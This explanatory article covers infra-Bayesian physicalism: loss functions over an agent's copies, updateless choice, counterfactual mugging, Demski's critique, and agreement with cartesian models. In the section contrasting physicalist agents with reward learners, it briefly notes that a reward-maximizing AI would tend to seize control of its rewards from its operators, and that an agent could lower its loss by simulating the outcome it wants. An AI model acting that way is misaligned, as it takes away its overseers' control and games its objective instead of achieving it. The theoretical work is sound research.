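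*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies a loss about another agent to a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend. In the post's version, the friend acts after her measurement and wants to minimize a loss that depends only on what Wigner observes. Each computational universe specifies a policy for both of them. The loss refers to Wigner's histories, so the friend's own program matters only through its effect on them.

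If the friend believes that her measurement collapsed the state of the laboratory, her best policy is to take the same action whatever she sees. If she treats the laboratory as a quantum system that did not collapse, a different policy is best, and the physicalist calculation yields that policy.

A loss need not refer to any agent. Kosoy and Appel give the example of maximizing the number of gliders in Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and gliders are small patterns that travel across it. Here, a history describes a finite region of the grid over time. It must include all the earlier cells needed to compute each later one. For a single cell, that means nine cells one step back and 25 cells two steps back. The history counts if all the lists in α agree on the results of these computations.

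The same method should work for an agent that wants diamonds, but its designers have to choose a theory of physics to replace the rules of Life. One definition of diamond might use its chemical properties and another its molecular structure, and the two might agree in our universe but differ in others. Kosoy and Appel think that human values are similar, except that people define most of what they value through an implicit theory of people and their relationships. They left open how to construct the loss when the theory involves chance.

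### Other selfish losses and the 2025 revision

In the original theory, if y stays the same, running more programs must never increase the loss. Every loss in the table of the two rooms meets this requirement. For a selfish agent, the requirement makes death the worst outcome for a given y. It also means that adding a copy of the agent can never increase the loss, however miserable the copy's life is.

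Kosoy and Appel found this odd, because people can imagine lives that seem worse than no life at all. They raised the possibility that such preferences reflect doubts about death. An agent that has never died cannot be certain that its experience will end, so it may give some weight to hypotheses under which its experience continues. Death would then seem better than the worst continuation.

Taking the best-off copy is only one way to meet the requirement. Kosoy noted that the loss could also be a sum over programs, but considered the minimum less extreme. With a sum, the loss could start at 1.2 and fall by 0.7 for "red, left", 0.2 for "red, right", 0.5 for "green, left" and nothing for "green, right". If the universe runs both rooms, raising the left arm in each gives a loss of 0, while switching to the right arm in the green room gives a loss of 0.5. The agent therefore cares about both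 copies, but it still cannot regard any experience as worse than none.

An agent can have a loss that breaks the requirement, such as the average over its experienced histories, but the original bridge transform makes such a loss behave differently from how it was meant to. Suppose the agent is in the red room with a perfect camera, and its policy is "left in red, right in green". If the universe runs only the red room, the average is 0.2. But the transform also allows α = {y₂}, under which the universe runs both rooms and the average is (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55. The worst-case rule uses the higher number, so the agent acts as though its copy in the green room exists.

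Kosoy has suggested a way for an AI that serves a human user to avoid the requirement. Each hypothesis would specify what the user does and observes in every physical state, and the loss could then be any function of the user's history. This brings back bridge rules and the penalty for their complexity, because each hypothesis must locate the user in the universe. The AI might therefore believe that it is in a simulation when an ordinary physicalist agent would not. Kosoy argued that this would not put the AI at odds with the user, who would find the same hypothesis compelling.

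*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) revises the theory to remove this requirement. It uses the conservative bridge transform, under which the agent can be certain that a program does not run. With the perfect camera, α is then {y₁, y₂} whenever the print shows a left arm, and the average is 0.2 as intended. According to the post, a selfish agent with several copies can now have many kinds of loss, whereas the original theory allowed it to care only about the best-off copy. The sum example shows that the original theory was less restrictive than this, but the revision does make losses like the average usable.

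The next table compares three selfish losses when the universe runs G on both rooms.

| Policy (red, green) | Best-off copy | Average | Worst-off copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Left, right | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Right, left | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Right, right | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the loss is the average over the agent's copies, or the loss of the worst-off copy, the agent has a reason to raise its left arm in the green room even if it is certain that the red room exists. An extra copy can also make the outcome worse, since if the agent raises its left arm everywhere, adding the green room to the red one increases the average loss from 0.2 to 0.3. Nonexistence no longer has to be the worst outcome either. An agent that assigns it a loss of 0.5 ranks it as worse than experiencing only "green, left" but better than experiencing only "green, right".

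The average counts each distinct history once, however many physical copies share it. Ten robots in red rooms and one in a green room, all raising their left arms, still have an average loss of 0.3, because α does not record how many robots have the same history. A more detailed description of the universe may also reveal a copy in the green room that the agent had ruled out. This can increase the loss for an agent that averages, but never for an agent that counts only its best-off copy.

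## Choosing a policy in advance instead of following rewards

The loss function assigns a number to every pair (y, α), but the agent never receives this number as a signal. It uses the numbers only to compare whole policies in advance, an approach Kosoy and Appel took from updateless decision theory.

### From single acts to whole policies

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI that can read its own source code, S. A string of bits, X, holds all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output, Y. Dai's AI keeps its original probabilities instead of updating them on X and then looking for the best Y, which is the usual approach. For each Y, it works out what would happen, in every world it considers possible, if S returned Y on input X.

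This first version still chose one act at a time, and Dai soon found a case where that seems to fail. Suppose someone copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating, and each receives $10 if their choices differ. Copy 1 asks what would follow if its program returned A on input "1". The answer depends on what the program returns on input "2", and the problem gives neither copy a reason to prefer A or B. If both copies break the tie in the same way, they make the same choice and get nothing.

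In 2010, Dai changed the theory so that the agent chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. Two of the four possible mappings here earn the money. Both copies run the same search with the same rule for ties, so they arrive at the same mapping, for instance "A on 1, B on 2", and each copy gives the output that the mapping assigns to its input. As one defender of the first version replied, that version would also succeed if the agent had suitable beliefs about how its two outputs are related, but whoever supplied those beliefs would already have solved the problem.

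McAllister writes the later version as a formula. The expected utility of a mapping f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes E, U(E) is the utility of an outcome, and M(f, E) is its probability on the supposition that the agent implements f. Most of the difficulty lies in M. Dai called it the agent's "mathematical intuition" and did not explain where it comes from.

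### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of updateless choice is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, an honest and very accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent faces the case where the coin has landed tails.

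After seeing tails, an agent that updates gives heads a probability of zero. It would lose $100 by paying and gain nothing, so it refuses. Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent still uses the probabilities from before the toss after it has seen tails, so it pays.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that an agent following causal decision theory refuses to pay once the coin has landed, although it would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. The same is true of an agent following evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. Both agents therefore have a reason to rewrite themselves before the toss. *Another attempt to explain UDT* sums up the updateless view as "You're all your copies at once". The agent's decision affects both the heads world and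 the tails world, and the two have equal weight.

### Kosoy's earlier measures of intelligence

In early 2014, Kosoy, then writing as Squark, tried to combine updateless choice with an agent that has no boundary. She started from the measure of intelligence on which AIXI scores highest and looked for a version that could score a program inside a machine that is part of the universe. She proposed treating the program as the answer to the decision problem of what a programmer should put into the machine. Each decision theory then gives a different measure of intelligence.

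Kosoy's first attempt compared three measures. The evidential measure takes the expected utility of universes in which the robot contains program q, so q gets credit merely for being common in pleasant universes. The causal measure is based on an imagined outside intervention that installs q, and it favours programs that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. For the updateless measure, Kosoy imagined a predictor with limited running time and asked how much its estimate of utility would rise if it learned that the program was q. There is no gain if the predictor has enough time to work out the program for itself, or too little time to use the information, so Kosoy took the largest gain in between. Comparing these gains across programs did not seem sensible, so the measure could be used to define the best program but not to score programs.

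The second attempt, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, replaced the time limit with a limit on the length of proofs. Every mathematical statement starts with a probability of ½, and the agent rules out combinations of statements that lead to a contradiction of length D or less. To score a program, one assumes that the robot contains it and calculates the expected utility at the largest D for which no proof refutes that assumption. In simple cases this handles the choice between the $5 and $10 bills correctly, because a short proof shows what each choice yields, but it takes a long proof to show which choice the agent will make.

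This version also needed a starting guess about the machine the agent runs on, which Kosoy called the innate model. A hypothesis that is L bits long and matches the innate model for T steps has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ × (1 − e^(−T/t)), where t is how long the agent expects the guess to hold. If t is 100, a hypothesis that matches for 100 steps keeps 63% of the 2⁻ᴸ weight, and one that matches for a single step keeps 1%.

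Kosoy described the result as "partially updated", because the innate model works like evidence the agent received before it started. The measure handled counterfactual mugging well if the agent existed in both the heads world and the tails world, but it did poorly in cases where the agent did not exist in the other world. The utility function was defined in terms of the innate model, which in its simple forms assumed the agent existed.

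A third version, from March 2014, used two universes. The program was chosen in an ideal universe, where the innate model always held. Utility depended on a separate physical universe, which came from a simplicity prior without any updating, and only logical inference connected the two. This removed the arbitrary number t and a weakness of the second version, in which an agent that discovered even a small early violation of its innate model would lose all grounds for trusting its own mind. But the agent in the ideal universe was cartesian again, and the utility function had to cover every possible universe. For example, an agent that valued gliders in the Game of Life needed a fixed way to decode any universe into a grid of cells, and a separate rule for scoring cells that broke the laws of the game.

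In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent still doesn't update, and its choice still matters through its logical consequences. Hypotheses that can leave the outputs of programs open replace the probabilities of mathematical statements. The bridge transform replaces the innate model and the decoder, because it determines from each hypothesis which programs the universe runs.

### The loss of a policy

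Suppose the agent has hypotheses Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on, with prior weights ζ₁, ζ₂ and so on that add up to one. Applying the bridge transform to each hypothesis and dropping the physical states leaves a belief Λᵢ about pairs (y, α). The agent mixes these beliefs by their prior weights, restricts the mixture to the pairs consistent with a policy π under the fair counterfactual, and takes the worst expected loss that remains:

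L_pol(π) = max θ(L), over all θ in (Σ ζᵢΛᵢ) ∩ ⊤_C_fair(π),

where θ(L) is the expected loss under the contribution θ. The agent follows a policy with the smallest L_pol.

There is a simpler way to write this. A mixture puts no weight outside C_fair(π) only if none of its ingredients does, so the agent can apply the restriction and find the worst case separately for each hypothesis. If ℓᵢ(π) is the worst-case loss of π under hypothesis i, then

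L_pol(π) = Σ ζᵢ × ℓᵢ(π).

The hypotheses and the fair counterfactual together play the role that M plays in McAllister's formula. Neither formula depends on what the agent has seen.

### The contrast with an agent that learns from rewards

AIXI and most agents in reinforcement learning work differently at nearly every step.

| | Agent that learns from rewards | Physicalist agent |
|---|---|---|
| What arrives at each step | an observation and a reward | an observation |
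| Where the goal comes from | whatever sends the rewards | a loss function fixed in advance |
| What an observation does to the hypotheses | lowers the weight of those that predicted it badly | nothing |
| What the agent chooses | the next action, by expected future reward | a whole policy, by expected loss under the prior |
| What it does at the next step | repeats the calculation | looks up the next action |

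Where the goal comes from matters because an agent that maximizes a signal can do well by controlling the signal. One reason *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* gives for avoiding rewards is that a real AI that maximized them would tend to take control of them from its operators. A physicalist agent that wants Alice to hear a song gains nothing by altering its own inputs, because its loss depends on whether the universe runs Alice's program with the song.

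This advantage has limits. The agent could also lower its loss by simulating Alice hearing the song. A selfish loss can be just a number taken from the agent's observations, which brings back the old incentive. The designers also have to write down the loss function, whereas a trainer who hands out rewards only has to recognize good behaviour.

### What takes the place of updating

An agent may be able to learn even if it never changes its hypotheses' weights. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the universe runs the agent's program on the red room, where the left arm has a loss of 0.2 and the right arm a loss of 0.7. Under the second, the universe never runs the program, and the loss is 0.9 whatever the policy.

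| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Loss supposing left | Loss supposing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universe runs the agent on red | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| The universe never runs the agent | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The totals differ by 0.25, all from the first hypothesis. The second adds 0.45 to both totals, so it doesn't affect the choice. An agent that updated on seeing a red room would discard the second hypothesis, compare 0.2 with 0.7, and raise the same arm. The physicalist agent never discards the hypothesis that it doesn't exist, but a hypothesis affects its choice only to the extent that the policy changes the loss under it.

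The same mechanism reproduces ordinary learning from uncertain evidence. Suppose the first hypothesis puts the agent in the red room with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and otherwise the agent is in the green room. In the red room, the left arm leads to a loss of 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.7 under the second, and the right arm does the reverse. With equal prior weights, the agent's choice for the red room adds this much to its total loss:

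- Left: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.125
- Right: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.325

A Bayesian who sees the red room updates to 0.9 and 0.1 and gets expected losses of 0.25 and 0.65. These are twice the other figures because Bayes' rule divides by the prior probability of seeing red, which is 0.5. Dividing both losses by the same number doesn't change which option is better, so the two agents behave alike whenever the response to an observation matters only in worlds where that observation occurs.

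A theory can gain influence over the agent's choices by explaining how the agent came to exist. Kosoy and Appel consider this an improvement on the cartesian agent. Suppose one theory gives the agent an 80% chance of existing in the red room and a rival gives it 1%. If the two have equal prior weight, the first has 80 times as much effect on the choice of arm.

Hypotheses under which too much happens usually lose influence over the agent's choice. Suppose the agent pulls one of two levers, and its loss is 0 if it then sees a prize and 1 if it does not. Under an ordinary hypothesis, only lever a brings the prize. Under an extravagant one, the universe runs the agent's program on both "prize" and "no prize" after either lever. Only the best-off copy counts, and that copy sees a prize whichever lever the agent pulls. The extravagant hypothesis therefore gives both levers a loss of 0, so the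 choice depends only on the ordinary one. But if the loss depended on the lever itself instead of the prize, the extravagant hypothesis would have its full effect. Kosoy and Appel call such losses contrived.

A hypothesis's influence on the choice of policy depends on both how likely the agent thinks it is and how much is at stake, so an unlikely hypothesis can determine the choice if the policy makes a big enough difference under it.

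### Counterfactual mugging for a physicalist agent

The agent departs from Bayesian behaviour when its response to an observation matters in worlds where the observation does not occur, as in counterfactual mugging. Here the money goes to Alice, since a selfish agent would also have to count Omega's simulation of it as its own experience. The loss is the amount by which the outcome falls short of $10,000.

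| Coin | Loss if the agent's policy is to pay | Loss if its policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0 | 10,000 |
| Tails | 10,100 | 10,000 |
| Expected loss | 5,050 | 10,000 |

The agent pays, since paying is better than refusing by 4,950 in expectation. The heads world still affects the choice after the agent has seen tails, because Omega's payment there depends on what the agent's program returns on the input "tails". That input is false in the heads world, but the fair counterfactual checks only the actions in the agent's memory, not its observations, so the supposed policy still applies.

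The case where Kosoy's second measure failed is less of a problem here. Suppose the heads world contains Omega but no robot. If Omega's payment depends on the output of the agent's program, the universe counts as running that program, which is all the theory means by the agent existing there. But the solution is incomplete. If the agent remembers earlier actions, and Omega starts its simulation with that memory already in place, the policy doesn't apply to the simulation, and the agent refuses to pay when heads and tails are separate hypotheses.

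The theory treats mathematics differently from coins. In a counterlogical mugging, Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, with even as heads and odd as tails. The agent's prior gives each a probability of ½. If Omega announces that the digit is odd, the calculation is the same as for the coin and the agent pays. But suppose the agent has calculated the digit on its own computer and got an odd result. In computational universes where the digit is even, that result is false, so the fair counterfactual does not impose any policy after it. The worst case in those universes is a loss of 10,000, whichever policy the agent considers. Paying therefore has an expected loss of ½ × 10,000 + ½ × 10,100 = 10,050, compared with 10,000 for refusing, so the agent refuses.

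The fair counterfactual therefore makes the agent updateless about coins but not about mathematics that it has checked with its own computer. Knightian uncertainty can also change the agent's answer. If a single hypothesis places no constraint on the digit, the worst case for paying is an odd digit, with a loss of 10,100, so the agent refuses to pay even if it has calculated nothing.

### The debate over updatelessness

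The argument for updatelessness is that no other way of choosing does better by the agent's own prior. An agent that updates will sometimes foresee that it will act in a way it would now prefer not to, which gives it a reason to make itself updateless. Dai has nevertheless described updateless decision theory as more a promising direction than a finished theory, because every rigorous version so far has serious open problems. Kosoy is more confident that its central intuition and many of its recommendations are right.

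Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues that updatelessness conflicts with learning. In one example, Omega returns every week forever, always using the same coin toss. An updateless agent pays each time, because a trade that is good once is good any number of times. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 to benefit a world where the coin landed heads. Some readers saw nothing wrong with paying and compared the example to a single mugging with higher stakes. Demski accepted that it mostly persuades people who already share the intuition.

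Demski's other example is harder to dismiss. Suppose the agent's prior gives a probability of ½ to living on Earth and ½ to living in Lizard World, where the lizards pay $20,000 to agents whose policy is to update. In advance, refusing Omega on Earth is worth ½ × $20,000 = $10,000, while paying is worth ½ × $4,950 = $2,475. So the agent refuses to pay Omega even when it has overwhelming evidence that it is on Earth. People who say that updateless decision theory solves counterfactual mugging assume that the prior contains nothing like Lizard World. But an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds.

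One reader objected that the strange worlds might cancel out, with as many punishing a given policy as rewarding it. Demski conceded that the original claim was too strong but still expected such worlds to outweigh the facts in many situations. Another reader pointed out that ordinary Bayesians have a similar problem, since someone might believe in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that agents that update can reduce this problem in ways that do not help an updateless agent with Lizard World.

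The fair counterfactual gives a physicalist agent some protection. If the lizards start the agent's program with a ready-made memory of acts on Earth that the universe never ran, the policy does not apply there, and a separate Lizard World hypothesis has no influence, but the hypothesis keeps its full influence if they simulate the agent from its first step. As an alternative, *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* considers an "atheist prior" that would exclude the possibility of living in a simulation, though Kosoy thought it might be very difficult to construct in practice.

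Demski's proposed compromise is a condition called Eventual Learning. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let Pₙ be what that prior would become after updating on everything the agent had observed by time n. At time t, the agent chooses its policy using older beliefs, P_f(t), where f(t) may lag far behind t but must eventually pass every number. Suppose f(t) is t/10, rounded down, and Omega reveals the result of the coin toss in week 1. The agent uses P₀ for the first nine weeks and pays $900. In week 10 it switches to P₁, which includes the result, and stops paying. If Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, the beliefs the agent uses are always too old to include the latest result, so it keeps paying. Both answers seem sensible, though Demski does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

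This is one form of the approach described in LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. In the original 2023 proposal, an agent could revise its prior when it became aware of a new possibility or changed its mind about how to set priors.

Demski also sketches a justification based on bargaining between possible worlds. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times with the same coin. An expected-value calculation favours paying all five times. If the two worlds instead agree to maximize the product of their final wealth, the agent should pay twice. The heads world ends with $20,500 and the tails world with $300, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying five times gives zero because the tails world has no money left. Demski calls the argument hand-wavy, and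 it leaves unexplained why a heads world that never happened should take part in the bargaining.

A related problem affects an agent that is unsure what to value. Suppose an AI thinks people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and it will find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Demski calls a hypothesis about values a "nosy neighbor" if it also assigns value to what happens in the world where it is false. The table gives the expected value of three policies, for ordinary hypotheses and for hypotheses that give both worlds equal weight.

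| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

With nosy hypotheses, the updateless AI makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. A physicalist loss can also be nosy, because it may depend on the output of any program, including programs that the universe does not run.

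Critics of Demski's compromise replied that an agent that updates on anything loses some of the strategic benefit of not updating. They argued that the agent must either update or not for any particular decision, and that no general rule can identify the safe updates in advance. Demski agreed about single decisions but argued that, over many similar ones, an agent can gain part of the benefit of each approach by accepting some offers and refusing others.

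The claim that updateless agents have no reason to change themselves is also uncertain. Demski knows of no theorem that proves it, and one reader argued that it is probably false. A programmer's decision about an AI today might be correlated with the choices of other humans, while the AI's own decision a thousand years later might be correlated with those of other superintelligences. The programmer would then not want the AI to act on correlations that the programmer's own choice lacks. Demski thought a theorem would have to assume that there are no such differences, which the reader considered a big assumption.

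In December 2025, Kosoy commented on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, agreeing that an agent cannot both be perfectly updateless and learn, because learning means eventually giving up its ties to worlds that did not happen. She compared this to the problem of traps, which are mistakes an agent cannot undo. To avoid traps, an agent has to rely on its prior, and this prevents it from discovering every opportunity.

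Kosoy thinks an agent should be updateless about physics but should learn about logic. In Demski's weekly mugging, this suggests that the agent should keep paying if Omega reuses a coin toss but eventually stop if Omega reuses a digit of π. The 2021 policy loss only partly does this, because it makes an exception to updatelessness for what the agent's own computer reports but not for a digit that Omega announces. Kosoy believes that a newer learning criterion for the theory implies something like Eventual Learning, but she has not yet proved it.

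## Simulated copies and agreement with the ordinary model

A physicalist agent assumes no boundary between itself and the world, but sometimes there is one. For example, the cartesian picture fits a chess program that receives moves and sends back moves well. A theory that replaces the cartesian picture should still give the usual answers in such cases. Kosoy and Appel tested this by translating ordinary hypotheses into physicalist ones and comparing the losses.

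### Translating an ordinary environment

An ordinary hypothesis W takes a policy π and returns W(π), a set of probability distributions over destinies. To translate it, Kosoy and Appel make the agent's program the only one in the list of computations, so that each computational universe is a policy. They use the destinies as the physical states. The translated hypothesis is

Θ_W = ⊤_Γ ⋉ W.

Here ⊤_Γ is total uncertainty about which policy the program implements, and ⋉ joins each policy to the distributions over destinies that W allows for it.

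Suppose a random event puts the agent in the red room with probability 0.6 and in the green room with probability 0.4. The policies y₁ to y₄ are again left–left, left–right, right–left and right–right, with the action for the red room listed first. The losses are the same as before.

| Destiny | Weight | Policies that could produce it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, left | 0.6 | y₁, y₂ | 0.2 |
| Red, right | 0.6 | y₃, y₄ | 0.7 |
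| Green, left | 0.4 | y₁, y₃ | 0.4 |
| Green, right | 0.4 | y₂, y₄ | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 2, but each policy can produce only one destiny per room, so the weights of its destinies add up to 1. An environment is causal if one fixed table of weights works for every policy in this way. The policy determines which rows apply but doesn't change the weights. A causal hypothesis is a set of such environments, with Knightian uncertainty about which one is true.

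Kosoy proved that for a causal hypothesis, the largest set α that the bridge transform allows alongside a given destiny is the set of policies that could produce that destiny. If the destiny is "red, left", α is {y₁, y₂}, as with the perfect camera. In general, the universe only has to run the agent's program on the histories that occur.

### Corollary 4.3

Let Λ_W be the belief about pairs (y, α) that remains after applying the bridge transform to Θ_W and dropping the physical states. Let ℓ be the ordinary loss of a destiny and L_phys the selfish loss built from it. Corollary 4.3 is the equation

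max θ(L_phys) over θ in Λ_W ∩ ⊤_C_fair(π) = max μ(ℓ) over μ in W(π).

The physicalist agent calculates the same worst-case loss for a policy as a cartesian agent would. In the example, the policy "left in red, right in green" has an ordinary expected loss of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. The physicalist calculation also gives 0.48, because the agent has only one experience in each case, with a loss of 0.2 in the red room and 0.9 in the green room.

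The proof first shows that if the destiny is d, the agent experiences only d and its earlier parts. If a history departs from d by an observation, the policies that could produce d differ in how they respond to that observation, so α does not determine the response. If a history departs from d by an action, every policy that could produce d takes a different action at that point. Since d is the only complete life the agent experiences, the selfish loss is ℓ(d).

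The proof must then rule out a worst case that involves some policy y other than π. The fair counterfactual keeps a pair only if y agrees with π on every history the agent takes responsibility for, and these histories include every step of d. So π could have produced d too. In a causal environment, d has the same weight under both policies, so y can never give a higher loss than π.

The corollary has two assumptions about W. The first is that W is causal, which excludes anyone who reacts to what the agent would do in a situation that does not arise. The second is that every destiny W allows for π is consistent with π, which excludes a computer that misreports what the agent's program does.

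Together, these assumptions also prevent the agent from simulating itself on anything except its own past. For example, an agent in the red room might order its computer to run the agent's program on the green room. An accurate computer will display the agent's response to green, so what the agent sees in the red room depends on its policy for the green room, which makes the environment non-causal.

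The translation adds further restrictions. The list of computations contains only the agent's program, so the agent cannot be uncertain about any other computation. The physical states record only the agent's actions and observations, so they leave out anything else in the universe that might run its program. The loss must also be a function of the agent's own destiny.

A hypothesis and its translation can have equal losses but different priors. The translated hypothesis has to refer to the agent's source code, so it is long if the code is long. Kosoy and Appel therefore expect an intelligent physicalist agent to give little prior weight to the idea that it is outside the world. An intelligent cartesian agent should likewise give little prior weight to physicalism, because a physicalist prior written in cartesian terms also has to include the agent's code.

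### Agents with a computer

Corollary 4.5 removes the restriction to a single program. A computational universe is now a pair (z, y), where z lists the outputs of all the other programs and y is still the agent's policy. The ordinary hypothesis takes a policy and returns a joint belief about z and the destiny. Kosoy and Appel call such a hypothesis a Turing law.

The corollary again requires the environment to be causal once z is given, and the computer's reports to match both z and the policy. It also requires that there be no entanglement between the agent and the other programs. For a single environment, this means that the joint belief splits into two parts:

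- a distribution over z that is the same for every policy
- a rule that gives the probability of each destiny, given z and the policy

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.8 to a program outputting 1 and 0.2 to it outputting 0. The agent can get the output from its computer and then bet on it, losing 1 if the bet is wrong. Betting on the output it gets has an expected loss of 0, and always betting on 1 has an expected loss of 0.2. The physicalist agent gets the same two figures as the ordinary model. The destiny depends on both the program and the policy, but the 0.8 does not change with the policy.

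Suppose that one of the other programs is G′, a rewritten version of the agent's program G that always gives the same output. G′ then outputs "left" with certainty if the agent's policy is to raise its left arm, and never if the policy is to raise its right arm. The distribution over z therefore depends on the policy, so the corollary does not apply. The corollary has to exclude this case because a physicalist agent that runs a copy of itself on its computer should expect to have the copy's experiences, whereas in the cartesian model it would only see the copy's output on a screen.

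The bridge transform is harder to calculate in this setting because a Turing law may or may not imply that the universe runs the other programs. Kosoy proved only that the result lies between two extremes, one where α settles the outputs of all the other programs and one where it settles none of them. These bounds are enough for the corollary because the selfish loss depends only on what α settles about the agent's own program, which is the same at both extremes.

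Both corollaries use the original bridge transform, but they should carry over to the conservative one in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. The selfish loss in these corollaries never falls as α grows, so its worst case is always among the maximal members of the original transform's result. The conservative transform keeps these members and adds nothing new.

### Where agreement fails

Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal but not causal. It is not causal because Omega pays $10,000 after heads only if the agent's policy is to pay $100 after tails, so the weight of the destiny "heads, receive $10,000" depends on how the agent would respond to tails. Pseudocausality is a weaker condition. It requires that if a distribution over destinies is possible under one policy, and a second policy could have produced every destiny in it, then the distribution is also possible under the second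 policy. The mugging meets this condition because tails has a real chance, so the distribution under either policy, paying or refusing, includes a destiny that the other could not have produced.

If counterfactual mugging is translated in the same way, the agent has an extra experience. Only policies that pay after tails can lead to "heads, receive $10,000", so in that outcome the universe counts as running the program on "tails" even though the coin landed heads. A selfish agent has to include that experience in its loss.

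The extra experience makes no difference in this case. Loss is measured as the shortfall from $10,000. The copy that sees tails has a loss of at least 10,000, and the agent in the heads world never has a larger loss than that. Since only the best-off copy counts, the expected losses are still 5,050 for paying and 10,000 for refusing.

### Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by running the agent's program. In the standard version, the simulated agent faces a closed box, as the real one does. Both have the same history when they choose, so a simulation that stops at the choice adds no new experience. If the loss is the shortfall from $1,001,000, it is $1,000 for taking one box and $1,000,000 for taking both. The selfish physicalist agent has the same losses as in the ordinary model, and it takes one box.

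The result changes if both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates the agent seeing a full large box, and fills the real one only if the simulated agent leaves the $1,000 behind. If the agent's policy is to take both boxes, its simulated copy sees the full box and takes both, so the real agent finds the large box empty.

| Policy | Real agent | Simulated copy | Ordinary loss | Physicalist selfish loss |
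|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box if it is full | sees it full, takes $1,000,000 | the same history | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always take both | sees it empty, takes $1,000 | sees it full, takes $1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The selfish agent takes both boxes. Its real copy gets $999,000 less than it could have, but the loss counts only the best-off copy, which is the one in the simulation. Using the fair counterfactual doesn't change this, because the simulation starts from the beginning and so contains no false memories of earlier actions.

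Kosoy and Appel suggest two repairs. One applies when the predictor shuts its simulations down early. Suppose the loss depends on how much money the agent still has the next day, and a thief might take all of it overnight. The simulated copy's history ends when it takes the boxes, and the selfish loss of an unfinished history is the loss of its worst continuation. The copy's loss is 1,001,000, worse than the real agent's 1,000,000, so the simulation no longer affects the result and the agent takes one box.

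This repair works only if the continuation is bad enough. If the thief could take at most half of the money, the simulated copy's loss would be 500,500, and it would still be the better-off copy. The agent would take one box, since a loss of 500,500 is worse than a loss of 1,000, but the loss from taking both boxes would not match the ordinary figure.

The repair also depends on counting only the best-off copy. In the revised theory, a selfish agent could instead average over its copies. Taking both boxes in the version without the thief would then give a loss of (0 + 1,000,000)/2 = 500,000. An averaging agent would make the ordinary choice without the repair, but again with a different loss.

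The other repair is to give up the purely selfish loss and count only copies in "baseline reality", outside any simulation. Kosoy and Appel did not work out such a loss. It could include unobserved states of the world in the agent's history, as their losses about other people do, so that a copy counts only if the universe also runs the right surroundings. But under the theory, simulated surroundings are equivalent to real ones, so a predictor that simulated them in enough detail would produce a copy that counts. The loss would have to refer to something in baseline reality that the simulation leaves out, such as the predictor itself.

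Kosoy and Appel left a general theorem about pseudocausal environments for future work. It would not cover the transparent boxes if the predictor is perfect. An agent that always takes both boxes is then certain to find the large one empty, and an agent that takes both only when the large one is empty would do the same in that situation. Pseudocausality requires that the second agent might also find the box empty, but a perfect predictor always fills it for that agent. The environment becomes pseudocausal if the predictor has a small chance of filling the box regardless of its prediction.

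### A quantum observer

Quantum mechanics is a harder test, because physicists disagree about what the ordinary answer is. In the Copenhagen interpretation, a measurement collapses the quantum state, and only one result occurs. In the many-worlds interpretation, the state never collapses and every result occurs in some branch. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* compares the theory with the Copenhagen interpretation in a toy model.

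The agent in the model has a policy and a memory tape. At each step, it measures its environment and writes the result and its action on the tape. The action changes the environment's quantum state. The agent and its environment evolve together without collapse. As before, the hypothesis does not specify the agent's policy, and it applies the Born rule to each possible measurement separately. The bridge transform then determines which observations the universe runs the agent's program on, and so which copies of the agent exist.

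The original transform never rules out that a program runs, so the upper probability that a given copy exists is always 1. The informative number is the upper probability that the copy does not exist. A small example shows that this number can differ from the Copenhagen probability that the agent does not make the observation.

Suppose an agent measures a qubit, which gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then takes one of two actions. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the probability that the agent does not see 0 is 0.5. But one possible joint measurement of the agent and the qubit has a result with probability 2/3 under the agent's actual policy and probability zero if the agent would have responded differently to 0. Whenever this result occurs, the physical state determines the agent's response to 0, so the universe runs the agent's program on 0, and a copy that sees 0 exists. The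 upper probability that this copy does not exist is therefore at most 1/3, and taking all measurements into account lowers it to about 0.13.

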